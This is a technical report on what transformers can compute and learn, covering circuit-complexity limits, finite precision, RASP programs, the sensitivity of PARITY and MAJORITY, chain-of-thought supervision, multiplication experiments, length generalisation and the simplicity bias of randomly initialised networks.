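*Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) points out that even with a polynomially long chain of thought, a model that has access to its whole history solves only problems in P, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

Zhou and Lu also show that a network can write fewer tokens by repeating its layers. In their construction, a network that applies its block L times per token needs L times fewer tokens to imitate a given machine, so a chain of 12,000 tokens shrinks to 1,000 if L is 12. They assume that the input is already suitably arranged in the network's memory, and they don't count the computation needed to put it there. Still, the length of a visible chain of thought is a poor measure of how many sequential steps a looped model has taken. Anyone who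 rules out a capacity because the chain is too short has to count the repetitions as well.

### The unproved separation

Furst, Saxe and Sipser's theorem shows that a single pass at fixed precision can't compute PARITY. The claim that a single pass with log N bits of precision can't evaluate formulas depends on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 are different. *Applicative theories can count* (Antonelli, Ertel and Skapinakis, 2026) described whether they differ as an open question in November 2026, and no answer seems to have appeared by early December. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, nobody has even ruled out that TC0 contains every problem in P.

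A proof that TC0 equals NC1 would reverse the verdict. Because the results of Svete and colleagues are exact, such a proof would imply that a padded transformer with log N bits can evaluate every formula in a single pass. Someone using these results therefore can't leave out the conjecture that the two classes differ.

Some limits don't depend on unproven conjectures. Antonelli and colleagues note that NC1 is provably smaller than PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. One of the hardest problems in PSPACE is to decide whether a statement such as "for every a there is a b such that for every c, the formula is true" holds. A single forward pass provably can't solve this problem for inputs of every length. But people rarely credit models with that capacity, and the capacities they do claim tend to involve problems for which no such proof is known.

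Most complexity theorists expect TC0 and NC1 to be different, mainly because long efforts to evaluate formulas with shallow threshold circuits have failed. The exponential time hypothesis had similar support until October 2026. Known lower bounds for threshold circuits are also very weak. A circuit of depth d needs at least about N^(1 + 1/c^d) wires to compute the PARITY of N bits, where c is about 2.41. At depth 10, the exponent is only 1.00015. Lijie Chen and Roei Tell proved in 2019 that a bound of the same form would separate TC0 from NC1 if it applied to certain functions in NC1 and held for every c greater than 1. Nobody had published such a bound by August 2026, though the improvement needed looks small.

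Whether TC0 and NC1 differ may not stay an open question for long, because AI systems have recently proved several limits on computation that had resisted people for decades. None of these results answers it yet. The proof in November that VP ≠ VNP concerns circuits that add and multiply numbers, and Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that it doesn't imply the corresponding statement about circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates. In the same month, researchers noticed that an OpenAI proof about matrix multiplication contained a limit on ordinary circuits. WATTBA's *AI-bewijs van OpenAI bevat mogelijk ongemerkt antwoord op vraag uit de jaren* (2026) reports that the number of gates needed to check a list for duplicates grows slightly faster than the list. Separating TC0 from NC1 would require showing that a function in NC1 needs more than polynomially many gates, though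 only in circuits of constant depth. The theoretical results in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list from early October, include a proof that PARITY is outside a quantum counterpart of AC0 but nothing on TC0 and NC1.

For now, the claim that a transformer can't evaluate formulas in one pass should include the condition "unless TC0 = NC1." Experts disagree about how soon P ≠ NP will be proved, but such a proof wouldn't separate TC0 from NC1. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow doesn't expect to live to see one, since it would have to rule out every efficient algorithm, including every possible setting of a neural network's weights. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, expects one before long. Neither discusses TC0 and NC1.

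### Finite contexts and 16-bit numbers

A deployed model has a maximum input length and a fixed number format, so the question is which assumption best approximates it at the relevant input lengths.

Whether the assumption of log N bits or of fixed precision fits better depends on where the program rounds. Kolaitis and Sengupta mention a maximum of 256,000 tokens, and counting that many exactly takes 18 bits. BF16, OPEN-1B's 16-bit format, has 8 significant bits, so a count kept in it stops at 256. The ordinary 32-bit format has 24 significant bits, so a count can reach about 16.8 million. Programs often store numbers in 16 bits but add them up in 32. While the sum is in 32 bits, the assumption of log N bits fits well, because the format can hold every count up to 256,000 exactly. After the program rounds the result back to BF16, the assumption of fixed precision fits better.

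In *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026) analyse how fixed precision affects addition. With three significant bits, for example, (1 + 4) + 5 is 10 but 1 + (4 + 5) is 8, because 9 rounds to 8. They assume that the network always adds the smallest numbers first. Beyond some point, further copies of a number then no longer change the total, just as adding ones in this format never gets past 8. Without positional encodings, such a network can't determine whether a string has more a's than b's, but it can determine whether there are exactly five a's. With unlimited precision and still no positional encodings, the network can compare a's with b's, but its output depends only on proportions, so it can't distinguish five a's among ten tokens from ten among twenty. Assuming unlimited precision therefore adds some capacities and removes others.

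Real networks can also avoid rounding errors at moderate lengths. OPEN-1B has 16 attention heads in each layer. If each head attends to a different stretch of 256 tokens, its count of the ones there is exact even in BF16, and together the heads cover 4,096 tokens. This won't work at every length, so the theorem about fixed precision still holds, but the theorem doesn't rule out a claim about strings of 1,000 bits.

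A 24-layer network that evaluates one symbol of a formula per layer can handle 24 symbols. If each layer instead evaluates one level of brackets throughout the formula, the network can handle a perfectly balanced formula with 2^24 inputs, or about 16.8 million. That is far more than the model can receive, so the TC0 limit doesn't rule out this capacity at any length the model accepts, even if TC0 and NC1 are different.

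A lopsided formula with 100 levels of nested brackets takes up only a few hundred tokens, but a network that evaluates one level per layer would run out of layers at the 25th level. A better method would first rearrange the formula into a balanced one, but a network may not have learned to do this. A tester can find out by increasing the depth of the brackets while keeping the number of tokens the same. If accuracy collapses when the depth reaches around the number of layers, the model probably evaluates formulas one level at a time, and the claim should cover only shallow formulas.

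### Writing the function as a transformer program

An impossibility argument can only count against a claim, so showing that a capacity is consistent with an architecture requires producing weights that compute the function. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) made this easier by introducing RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. The "select" operation determines which positions attend to which, "aggregate" averages the values at the selected positions, and all other operations work on one position at a time, as a feed-forward step does. The number of selections that must happen in sequence roughly indicates how many layers the program needs.

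A RASP program can test for more ones than zeros by averaging all the bits and comparing the result with one half. This requires only one selection, so one layer should be enough.

A RASP program for PARITY can use one selection to make the number of ones, k, available at every position. It can then test whether k is odd, because RASP allows any function of the values at a single position. But a feed-forward step with a fixed number of units can't compute this test for every k, because the correct answer alternates between yes and no as k increases, and each unit can make the output change direction only once or so. About 40 units are enough for strings of 40 bits, and the number needed grows with the length of the string.

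There is a way around this if the positional encodings mark each position as odd or even. Number the positions from 1, with a start symbol at position 0:

1. Every position attends to the whole string and works out k, the number of ones.
2. Each position checks whether its own number equals k.
3. The last position attends to the one that matched and copies its label, odd or even.

The string 1011 has three 1s, so k is 3, and position 3 is odd. The string 0000 has no 1s, so k is 0, which is the position of the start symbol and is even. David Chiang and Peter Cholak built a two-layer transformer on much the same idea in 2022.

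The program establishes that the capacity is consistent with a given model only if the model can carry out every line. The model has to hold k exactly, which depends on its precision, and its attention has to single out one position among many, which gets harder for softmax as the string gets longer. Its positional encodings also have to distinguish odd positions from even ones. As Svete and colleagues point out, positional encodings can give a network information that it couldn't compute itself, so a network may be able to compute a function with one kind of encoding but not with another.

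Failing to find a program usually proves nothing, because a cleverer programmer might succeed. For a restricted language called B-RASP, however, it is sometimes possible to prove that no program exists. In B-RASP every value is a single bit, and attention picks out one position at a time. "Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages" reports that B-RASP programs match exactly the transformers with that kind of attention and no positional encodings. One B-RASP program recognises strings whose bits alternate. Each position marks an error if its bit is the same as its left-hand neighbour's, and the last position then checks for errors. No B-RASP program computes PARITY, because the language can express only properties that first-order logic can define from the order of the symbols, and first-order logic cannot define PARITY this way.

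Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Researchers can then run the network to find the input length at which rounding errors make its answers wrong. But Tracr sets these weights directly, and gradient descent may never find them.

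## Checking a capacity against the training procedure

Chiang and Cholak constructed a two-layer transformer that computes PARITY, but they failed to reach such weights by gradient descent. Recurrent networks, which read a string one bit at a time and update a stored state, learn PARITY easily and still compute it correctly on longer strings. A capacity that passes the check against the architecture can therefore still fail the check against the training procedure.

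The earlier hand-built networks for PARITY each relied on something that ordinary transformers lack, which could have explained the failures in training. Chiang and Cholak's positional encodings give each position as a fraction of the string's length, so they all change when the string grows. A later two-layer design needs a kind of attention that gradient descent can't train. Kozachinskiy and colleagues have now built a four-layer transformer for PARITY without these features, so the failures need another explanation. Their transformer uses softmax attention, its positional encodings don't depend on the string's length, and it works whether or not tokens can attend to later ones.

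### Sensitivity

In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin look for the explanation in how strongly a function's output depends on single bits. A function's sensitivity on a given string is the number of single-bit changes that alter the output. Its average sensitivity at length n is the mean over all 2^n strings.

On the string 10110, PARITY has a sensitivity of 5, because changing any of the five bits flips the parity. MAJORITY, which outputs 1 if more than half of the bits are ones, has a sensitivity of 3 on the same string. Changing any of the three ones leaves only two, which flips the output, but changing a zero makes no difference. On 11110, MAJORITY has a sensitivity of 0, because at least three of the five bits are still ones after any single change.

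PARITY has a sensitivity of 5 on every five-bit string, so its average is also 5. For MAJORITY, the 20 strings with two or three ones have a sensitivity of 3 and the other 12 have a sensitivity of 0, so the average is 60/32, or 1.875. The gap widens with string length because MAJORITY's average grows only as the square root of the length. At 101 bits it is about 8, while PARITY's is 101.

Kozachinskiy and colleagues use average sensitivity to prove that no one-layer transformer computes PARITY. Each attention head in a single layer outputs a ratio of weighted sums of the bits. They show that functions built from a fixed number of such ratios have an average sensitivity of at most about √n, up to logarithmic factors. PARITY exceeds this limit, unlike MAJORITY. With two or more layers, the architecture no longer rules PARITY out, but its sensitivity still makes it hard to learn.

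### Why small changes to the weights destroy PARITY

If a network has to report whether a string of 1,000 bits contains an odd or even number of 1s, flipping one bit must change its answer. But if an attention head averages the bits, the flip changes the average by only 0.001, so something must magnify the difference about a thousandfold. Very large weights can do this, and so can layer normalisation, a standard step that subtracts the mean from each token's list of numbers and divides by the standard deviation. It turns the list (0.5001, 0.4999) into (1, −1), which magnifies the difference by 10,000. But it magnifies errors just as much. If a slight change to the weights shifts the average by 0.001, the network responds as though a bit had flipped.

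Hahn and Rofin prove that transformers with layer normalisation can't avoid this. They measure how sharp a solution is by changing the weights θ by a random amount Δ of size ρ and averaging the squared change in the output over all strings x and all directions of Δ:

sharpness = average of (T_{θ+Δ}(x) − T_θ(x))²

If the network's outputs are −1 and 1, then for arbitrarily small ρ the sharpness on long enough strings is at least the average sensitivity divided by n, minus a term that is negligible in wide networks. The theorem requires the network's width to be more than 12 times its number of layers, which is true of most language models. LLaMA 7B, for example, has a width of 4,096 and 32 layers.

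For PARITY, the average sensitivity divided by n is 1. A network that always outputs 0, halfway between the two answers, also differs from PARITY by a squared distance of 1. On long strings, a tiny random change to the weights therefore does at least as much damage as replacing the network with that constant one. For MAJORITY, the ratio is about 0.08 at 101 bits and keeps shrinking as strings get longer, so the theorem predicts no such problem.

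The proof shows that a random change to the weights almost always enlarges the tiny standard deviations that the magnification depends on. The network's sensitivity then drops sharply, and a function with low sensitivity has to differ from PARITY on many strings. Weights that compute PARITY are therefore isolated, because almost all nearby weights compute very different functions. Training would have to find them almost exactly, and slightly different weights that work on short strings will fail on longer ones.

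Hahn and Rofin checked this by training two-layer transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, with ten random starts for each function and length. They discarded the runs that failed to learn and added random noise to the weights of the rest. Sharpness rose by about 0.05 per bit for PARITY, coming close to 1 at around 30 bits, and by 0.0018 per bit for MAJORITY. In the runs that learned PARITY on 25 bits, sharpness rose abruptly when the error fell to zero.

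These runs also show that training can produce networks that compute PARITY on short strings. With the standard settings in these experiments, a network saw about ten million strings. That is less than 1% of the billion or so 30-bit strings, so the networks that succeeded at that length hadn't memorised the answers. A claim that a transformer has learned PARITY on 25-bit strings may well be true. The same claim about strings of several hundred bits is much harder to believe, and Hahn and Rofin found it infeasible to train comparable networks on PARITY at those lengths.

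In another experiment, they generated random yes-or-no functions on 10-bit strings, trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 strings, and had the trained networks label the rest. The networks learned functions that were less sensitive than the true ones. This suggests that if someone wrongly concludes from a sample of inputs that a network computes a highly sensitive function, the network most likely computes a less sensitive one that gives the same outputs on that sample.

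The theorem concerns very long strings and networks in which every token can attend to every other, whereas language models attend only backwards. It describes the loss landscape but not the path that training takes through it. It is reasonable to infer that gradient descent will miss an isolated solution, but Hahn and Rofin haven't proved this. The theorem also doesn't cover the new four-layer network, which has no layer normalisation and whose positional encodings may grow with position.

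Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, connect sharpness to errors on new inputs. Any function of a string of bits is a weighted sum of parities, each taken over some subset of the bits. Its degree D is the size of the largest subset, and its sparsity ω is the number of parities in the sum. PARITY on 20 bits has a sparsity of 1 and a degree of 20. They constructed weights for functions of a given degree and sparsity and showed that the sharpness of those weights grows at most in proportion to ωD³. This bound is a thousand times larger for the parity of 20 bits than for the parity of 2.

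From this they derive an upper limit on a network's error on unseen strings, assuming that training finds weights no larger and no sharper than the ones they wrote out. In their experiments, the learned weights were smaller and less sharp by a factor of about 100, which supports the assumption, and errors on new strings grew faster than linearly with the degree. But they couldn't get training to converge above degree 5, so the assumption is untested where it matters most for PARITY. An upper limit also can't show that a function is hard to learn, since the true error may be far below it. The evidence for hardness is still Hahn and Rofin's theorem and the many failed attempts at training.

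### When the gradient doesn't reveal which bits matter

People often cite another result to explain why networks struggle with parity, but it concerns a different problem. Someone secretly picks one of the 2^d subsets of a string's d bits and labels each string by whether it has an odd or even number of ones in that subset. The network has to work out the subset from labelled strings.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, asked how much the gradient depends on the secret subset. Let p(x) be the network's output, h(x) the correct label, −1 or 1, and p′(x) the rate at which the output changes as the weights change. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is the average over all strings of

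(p(x) − h(x)) · p′(x).

Only the part with h(x)p′(x) depends on the subset, and its average measures how strongly p′ correlates with the parity h. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings, so they are uncorrelated, and p′ can't correlate strongly with many uncorrelated functions at once. The squares of its correlations with all the parities add up to at most G², the average squared size of p′. Spreading this total over all the functions in the family H gives

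Var ≤ G²/|H| = G²/2^d,

where Var is the average squared distance between the gradient for one secret subset and the average gradient over all subsets.

If G is 1 and d is 30, the gradient for the right subset typically differs from the average by at most 0.00003. If d is 100, it differs by less than 10^-15. When the gradient has a size of about 1, 32-bit arithmetic is accurate to about seven digits and rounds this smaller difference away. Training then updates the network in practically the same way whichever subset is correct. The calculation doesn't depend on the architecture, so a bigger or deeper network won't help unless its G is extremely large. In an experiment with a network big enough to compute any of these parities, accuracy stayed at chance when d reached about 30.

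The result applies when the correct function is an unknown member of a large family. It doesn't apply to PARITY as this report defines it, because that function always uses every bit, so the family has only one member. With |H| = 1, the formula allows a variance of G², which is no restriction. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that a recurrent network can learn the parity of all the bits. Someone arguing that a transformer can't have learned PARITY therefore can't rely on the claim that gradients carry no information about parities, and needs Hahn and Rofin's theorem instead.

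Even for the whole family, the result doesn't make learning impossible, because it concerns gradients that are averaged over many strings and contain some error. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the right algorithm can reconstruct the secret subset from the gradients on individual strings. Each labelled string gives an equation about which bits belong to the subset, and d independent equations are enough to solve for it. For example, if the string 100 has odd parity within the subset, the first bit must belong to it. A network designed for the purpose could therefore learn parities through gradient descent, but that is little evidence about what ordinary networks can learn with ordinary training.

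### Supervised intermediate steps

Training on the steps of the calculation as well as the answer removes the obstacle. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, break the problem into parities of two bits. If the secret subset consists of bits 1, 4, 6 and 7, the steps are the parity of bits 1 and 4, the parity of bits 6 and 7, and the parity of those two results. The training data contain the correct value at every step. When the model predicts the next value, it receives the correct earlier ones, a method called teacher forcing.

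This shrinks the search, because there are about 1.8 × 10^18 ways to choose 32 bits out of 64 but only 2,016 ways to choose two. The signal is also much stronger. Across 100,000 examples, the parity of the right pair matches the label of its step every time, so its contributions to the gradient add up to 100,000 in suitable units. A wrong pair's contributions mostly cancel, typically leaving a few hundred. Kim and Suzuki prove that, with enough examples, a one-layer transformer can learn any such parity in a single update of its weights. In their simplified transformer, attention depends only on position, and the feed-forward step already turns the average of two bits into their parity. The speed of learning in the theorem therefore doesn't carry over to a real language model.

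Kim and Suzuki's experiments used 64-bit strings and secret subsets of 8, 16 or 32 bits. With teacher forcing, the model learned the parity of 32 bits. A model trained only on final answers made no progress, even though it also ran one pass for each step. It had the extra computing power of a chain of thought but no supervision of the steps, so the supervision must have made the difference. A third model had supervised steps but had to build on its own earlier outputs, and its early mistakes ruined the later steps until the researchers added a filter to block those mistakes.

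The same remedy works for PARITY on all the bits. When a transformer writes down the running parity as a chain of thought, the sensitivity of each step does not depend on the length of the string. Hahn and Rofin found that sharpness then remained low even at around 300 bits. Lintilhac and Shaikh reach a similar conclusion, since their upper bound on the error grows linearly with string length when there are intermediate steps and exponentially when there are none. Assessing a claim about a model therefore requires knowing whether its training data included worked solutions or only answers.

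### The multiplication studies

The same obstacle arises with multiplication as with parities. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers from scratch to multiply two four-digit numbers, using a single pass for each digit of the answer and writing no intermediate steps. After ordinary training on 80,800 problems, a network got about 1% of the answers right. A 12-layer network did no better.

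The researchers trained another network with the same two-layer architecture using implicit chain of thought. At first, the training examples included the working, such as 48 + 360 for 12 × 34. The researchers then removed a few tokens of the working at each stage until only the question and the answer remained. This network got every test problem right without writing any working. The architecture can therefore do the task, so the other network's failure must come from its training.

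To see where ordinary training goes wrong, Bai and colleagues tracked each digit of the answer separately. The ordinarily trained network quickly learned the first digit and the last two, and later the third from the right, but never the four in the middle. The last digit depends on only one pair of digits from the two numbers, whereas the fourth from the right depends on ten pairs, through products and carries. The successful network used its first layer to store products of pairs and its second layer to collect the ones it needed, but the ordinarily trained network never developed this arrangement. When the researchers also trained it to predict the running total behind each digit, its accuracy rose to 99%.

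The failed network still got about 81% of the individual digits right. An evaluator who scored each digit separately might have concluded that it could multiply with occasional errors, although it had no working method for half of the answer.

Bai and colleagues blame long-range dependencies, in which a digit of the answer depends on distant digits of the input. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that these dependencies come from writing the numbers in a line. Wei arranged the products of all pairs of bits in a grid and trained a tiny network with 321 weights to update each cell from its neighbours. After training on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, the network made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 bits. Transformers and Mamba learned the single update perfectly from the same grid, but failed when they had to repeat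 it on larger grids.

Wei's network had a great deal of help, because the grid already contains the products, the training data supplied the correct result of every update, and the number of updates grows with the length of the numbers. The experiment shows that difficulty depends on how someone writes the input, which network processes it and what the training rewards, as well as on multiplication itself. "A two-layer transformer trained only on questions and answers doesn't learn the middle digits" is therefore specific enough to count against a claim, while "Transformers can't learn to multiply" is too vague. None of this shows that current commercial models can't multiply, since they can write out the steps or use a calculator.

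### Longer inputs as a test of which function a network learned

A network that gives the right parity for every string up to the maximum length in its training data may still have learned a rule that fails on longer strings. Researchers call success on these longer strings "length generalisation" and have tried to predict which functions allow it.

Hattie Zhou and colleagues proposed the RASP-L conjecture, which says that transformers tend to generalise to longer inputs on exactly those tasks that have a short program in RASP-L. This language is a version of RASP that restricts how programs can use positions. Nobody had fully defined it, so it was hard to prove that a task had no program. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, replaced RASP-L with an extended form of C-RASP. A C-RASP program can count the earlier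 positions that have some property, add and subtract counts, and compare them. For MAJORITY, it counts the ones and the zeros and checks which count is larger. The extended language can also use repeating patterns of positions, such as odd and even, and refer to nearby positions, such as the one just before.

Huang and colleagues proved that PARITY has no program even in the extended language. The RASP program for PARITY in the previous section needs one position to look up another by its number at any distance, and C-RASP doesn't allow this. They also proved that a related kind of idealised transformer can't copy arbitrary strings or add numbers of any length. All these tasks are in TC0, so they would have passed the check against circuit classes.

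The main theorem of "A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers" concerns an idealised form of training. For each length n, the learner picks the simplest transformer that is correct on every input up to length n/2. Simplicity is measured by the number of layers, the size of the weights and the amount of attention between distant positions. If the function has a C-RASP program, then for all sufficiently large n the chosen transformer is also correct on every input up to length n. This is because the preference for simplicity leaves only finitely many candidate algorithms, and each wrong one makes a mistake at some length. Once the training inputs are long enough, only correct candidates remain.

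Real training doesn't use every input or search for the simplest network, and the theorem gives no estimate of how long the training inputs must be, so experiments are important evidence. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. They placed each training input at a random offset so that training covered all the positions. On 17 simple formal languages, the networks succeeded on the 13 that have a C-RASP program and failed on the other four. One of the failures was the apparently trivial task of recognising strings in which the last letter other than "e" is "b". The results also matched the predictions on eight further tasks, including copying. The theorem guarantees only success, so the prediction of failure depends on experiments like these.

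Later work still uses this approach and much of its idealisation. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes C-RASP as the standard formalism for studying these abilities. It uses a successor, C*-RASP, whose guarantee also assumes an idealised learner. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) estimates how many examples a transformer needs to learn a given C-RASP program, but notes that nobody has tested how the loss landscape affects length generalisation.

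### What pretraining changes

Most of these experiments used small networks trained from scratch on one task. A large language model is first trained on vast amounts of text, which might give it abilities that a small network would never develop. Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer*, tested this with copying and retrieval. In one retrieval task, the model sees a string such as "k a p a m" and has to output the letter after the first "a", which is "p". In another, it has to output the letter after the last "a", which is "m". Only the version with the first "a" has a C-RASP program. The same is true when the model has to output the letter before the "a" instead.

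Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models of two sizes each were tested on the tasks, with strings of up to 50 symbols. Direction made a large difference. Every model was better at finding the letter after the "a" than the letter before it, and better at copying forwards than backwards. The models also did badly at retrieving the letter after the first "a", even though a program exists for that task, and copied strings with repeated symbols almost perfectly, even though no program exists for doing so. Ordinary text often repeats an earlier phrase but rarely reverses one. Pretraining had strengthened some abilities but not others that the same architecture could learn just as well.

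The predicted weakness in copying appeared on longer texts, when Veitsman and colleagues had the models copy paragraphs of about 500 tokens of meaningless Latin. The mistakes almost always began at a token that occurred more than once in the paragraph and was followed by different tokens in different places, so the model could lose track of its position. The models copied passages from recent scientific papers perfectly, presumably because the meaning helped them keep track.

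Veitsman and colleagues then fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2 on each task with inputs of up to 100 tokens and tested it on inputs of up to 200. The difference between directions largely disappeared. The model was perfect on all six tasks that have a C-RASP program and got worse on the four that don't. This suggests that pretraining on text doesn't remove the limit on length generalisation, at least for one fairly small model. They acknowledge that they didn't test closed models and that the limit may matter less for models whose training already includes very long inputs. Such a model could copy everything its users give it and still lack the capacity to copy strings of every length.

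### Verdicts that depend on data and scale

Someone may overturn any of these results by changing the training. Bai and colleagues raised accuracy on multiplication from about 1% to 99% by adding one task. Wei reports that another group raised accuracy on five-digit multiplication from 0% to 99.9% by reversing the digits, adding layers, starting with short problems and balancing the examples. Scale may help too, since Bai and colleagues cite a model with two billion weights that reached 95%, although the 12-layer network failed. Unlike a theorem about the architecture, which holds under any training procedure, a result about learning may hold only until someone finds a better procedure.

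The objection is right about claims of the form "transformers can't learn f". But a capacity claim usually concerns a particular network that has already been trained. Its size, its training data and the order of that data are fixed, and a procedure that nobody used to train it doesn't make it more likely to have learned f. Outsiders often don't know the training procedure, though. If a company doesn't disclose whether the training data included worked solutions, outsiders can say only that the capacity is unlikely unless the data included them.

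Evidence from behaviour can also outweigh evidence that training was unlikely to produce a capacity. Suppose that, given how a network was trained, there is one chance in a thousand that it computes PARITY on 1,000-bit strings, and that otherwise it guesses. If it then answers correctly for 20 random strings, the odds are about a thousand to one that it computes PARITY, because a guessing network would get all 20 right only about once in a million attempts. In practice, the alternative is seldom pure guessing. Nearly all random 1,000-bit strings have between 400 and 600 ones, so a network that had learned the right answer only for counts in that range would also pass. The tester should therefore include strings with very few or very many ones. If a theorem showed that no weights could compute PARITY at that length, the network would have to fail on some other strings even if it answered correctly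 on every string tested.

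## Checking a capacity against the initial weights

A network with random weights already computes a function before training, because it gives an output for every input. Gradient descent then changes that function step by step. If nearly all random weights compute functions of one kind, it takes more evidence to show that training ended at a function of a very different kind.

### What untrained networks compute

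Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured how often random weights produce each function. Their network took seven bits and output one, so there were 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38, and they checked that it could compute almost all of them. They drew random weights up to ten billion times. Some functions came up repeatedly, which would almost certainly not have happened if all functions were equally likely. The counts closely fitted a rule that gives the r-th most common function a probability of about 1/(89r). Under this rule, the most common function would take about 1% of the draws and the rarest would have a probability of about 3 × 10^-41. The figure for the rarest function is an extrapolation, because ten billion draws can't measure a probability far below one in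 ten billion.

The common functions were simple, in that a compression program could greatly shorten the list of each function's 128 outputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues argued that networks do well on new data because the functions people want them to learn are mostly simple too. For part of this argument, they assumed that gradient descent samples more or less at random from the weights that fit the training data.

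*Neural Redshift* (Teney et al., 2024) traced the preference for simple functions to particular components. Networks with random weights computed simple functions if they used ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. Residual connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer unchanged, and layer normalisation also helped keep the functions simple. With other operations, such as sine, the functions became more complex as the weights grew. Transformers have a similar bias. An untrained GPT-2, started from a single random token, generated fairly repetitive text rather than noise.

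The preference persisted after training. In one task, networks had to decide whether the sum of a list of integers left a small or a large remainder when divided by M. A smaller M makes the answer alternate more often as the sum grows. ReLU networks learned the training examples perfectly for M = 10, 7 and 4, but answered new examples correctly only for M = 10. Some networks with other operations solved all three versions once the researchers tuned them to prefer more complex functions.

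Teney and colleagues started gradient descent from weights that computed a complex function, in an architecture that favours simple ones, and training still didn't produce a complex function. This result counts against other researchers' earlier conclusion, drawn from similar correlations, that a complex starting function causes a complex final one. Teney and colleagues concluded that the architecture influences both random and trained networks. If so, random networks are useful evidence about a trained network even if training moves the weights a long way.

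### The sensitivity profile

PARITY can be described in one sentence but is hard for transformers to learn, so compressibility is a poor predictor of its difficulty. Kövér and colleagues therefore classify functions by sensitivity. They count how many strings of each length have a sensitivity of 0, 1, and so on, and call these counts the function's sensitivity profile. Hahn and Rofin instead average sensitivity over strings.

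The profiles for five-bit strings show what the average leaves out. FIRST is the function that outputs the first bit.

| Function | Strings with sensitivity 0 | Sensitivity 1 | Sensitivity 3 | Sensitivity 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | 0 | 0 | 0 | 32 | 5 |
| MAJORITY | 12 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 1.875 |
| FIRST | 0 | 32 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

FIRST has the lowest average sensitivity of the three functions, which makes it look like the easiest. But changing the first bit always changes its output, so, like PARITY, it has no string with a sensitivity of 0. For MAJORITY at 101 bits, about 84% of strings have a sensitivity of 0, because they are far enough from a tie that changing any one bit doesn't change the output.

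Kövér and colleagues prove that random transformers have such strings too. In their model, a transformer reads N bits and outputs a number. An output of at least ξ counts as "yes" and one of at most −ξ counts as "no", where ξ is a fixed positive margin, and anything in between counts as no answer. Layer normalisation usually adds a small constant ε to the variance so that the program never divides by zero, but the main theorem sets ε to 0. Let D be the width of the network and L its number of layers, and draw the weights uniformly from a bounded region. With probability 1, the network then has at least

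N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5)

strings of length N with a sensitivity of 0, for all sufficiently large N.

Almost all weights therefore fail to compute a function with fewer such strings once N is large enough. PARITY and FIRST have none, so the weights that compute either of them at every length have measure zero, meaning they take up no volume. A line likewise takes up no area in a square, and a point chosen at random in the square has zero probability of landing on it, even though the line contains infinitely many points. The theorem doesn't exclude MAJORITY, whose number of such strings grows exponentially with N. Kövér and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, that the weights for MAJORITY have positive volume.

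The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Flipping one bit among N changes what the last token receives by about 1/N, multiplied by any magnification from layer normalisation.
2. Layer normalisation magnifies strongly only when a token's D numbers are nearly equal.
3. Each layer adds a random amount, between −ρ and ρ, to each of the numbers. The probability that their standard deviation ends up below η is at most (√D × η/ρ)^(D−1), which is tiny in a wide network if η is small.
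4. The probabilities of an exception at each length therefore have a finite sum. By a standard result, the Borel–Cantelli lemma, only finitely many lengths are then exceptions, with probability 1.

Random transformers have far more strings with a sensitivity of 0 than a function chosen by flipping a coin for every string. In a function chosen that way, each string has a sensitivity of 0 with probability 1/2^N. There are 2^N strings, so the function has one such string on average, and a 37% chance of having none. The transformers' bias therefore isn't a side effect of there being more functions with low sensitivity.

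### How long a string has to be

The formula applies only when N is sufficiently large, and N = 100 is too small for a network with a width of 512 and 4 layers. The exponent for this network is 511/8 − 5, or about 59, so at N = 100 the formula gives about 10^118 strings with a sensitivity of 0, but only about 10^30 strings of that length exist. The formula keeps giving more strings than exist until N reaches 534.

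The theorem may not take effect until much later than that. In the proof, η is roughly N^(−1/(2L)). If ρ is 1, the bound in the third step falls below 1 only when N is greater than D^L, which for this network is 512^4, or about 70 billion bits. A better proof might show that the real threshold is much lower, but this one establishes nothing about prompts of ordinary length.

Kövér and colleagues provide separate evidence from experiments on 100-bit strings. They drew random weights in four ways, with 500 transformers for each, and measured sensitivity on samples of 10,000 strings. The great majority of strings had a sensitivity at or near 0. They then trained transformers on 10,000 strings per function. Every network trained on FIRST or MAJORITY learned it perfectly, with sensitivities of 1 for FIRST and either 0 or about 50 for MAJORITY. Networks trained on PARITY became more sensitive but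 never reached a sensitivity of 100 on every string, as PARITY requires.

These results support a bias towards low sensitivity, but they don't test the theorem. The strings were too short, and the networks had a small positive ε. Some networks were also too narrow, because the exponent is positive only if D is greater than 10L + 1, and the smallest width was 16.

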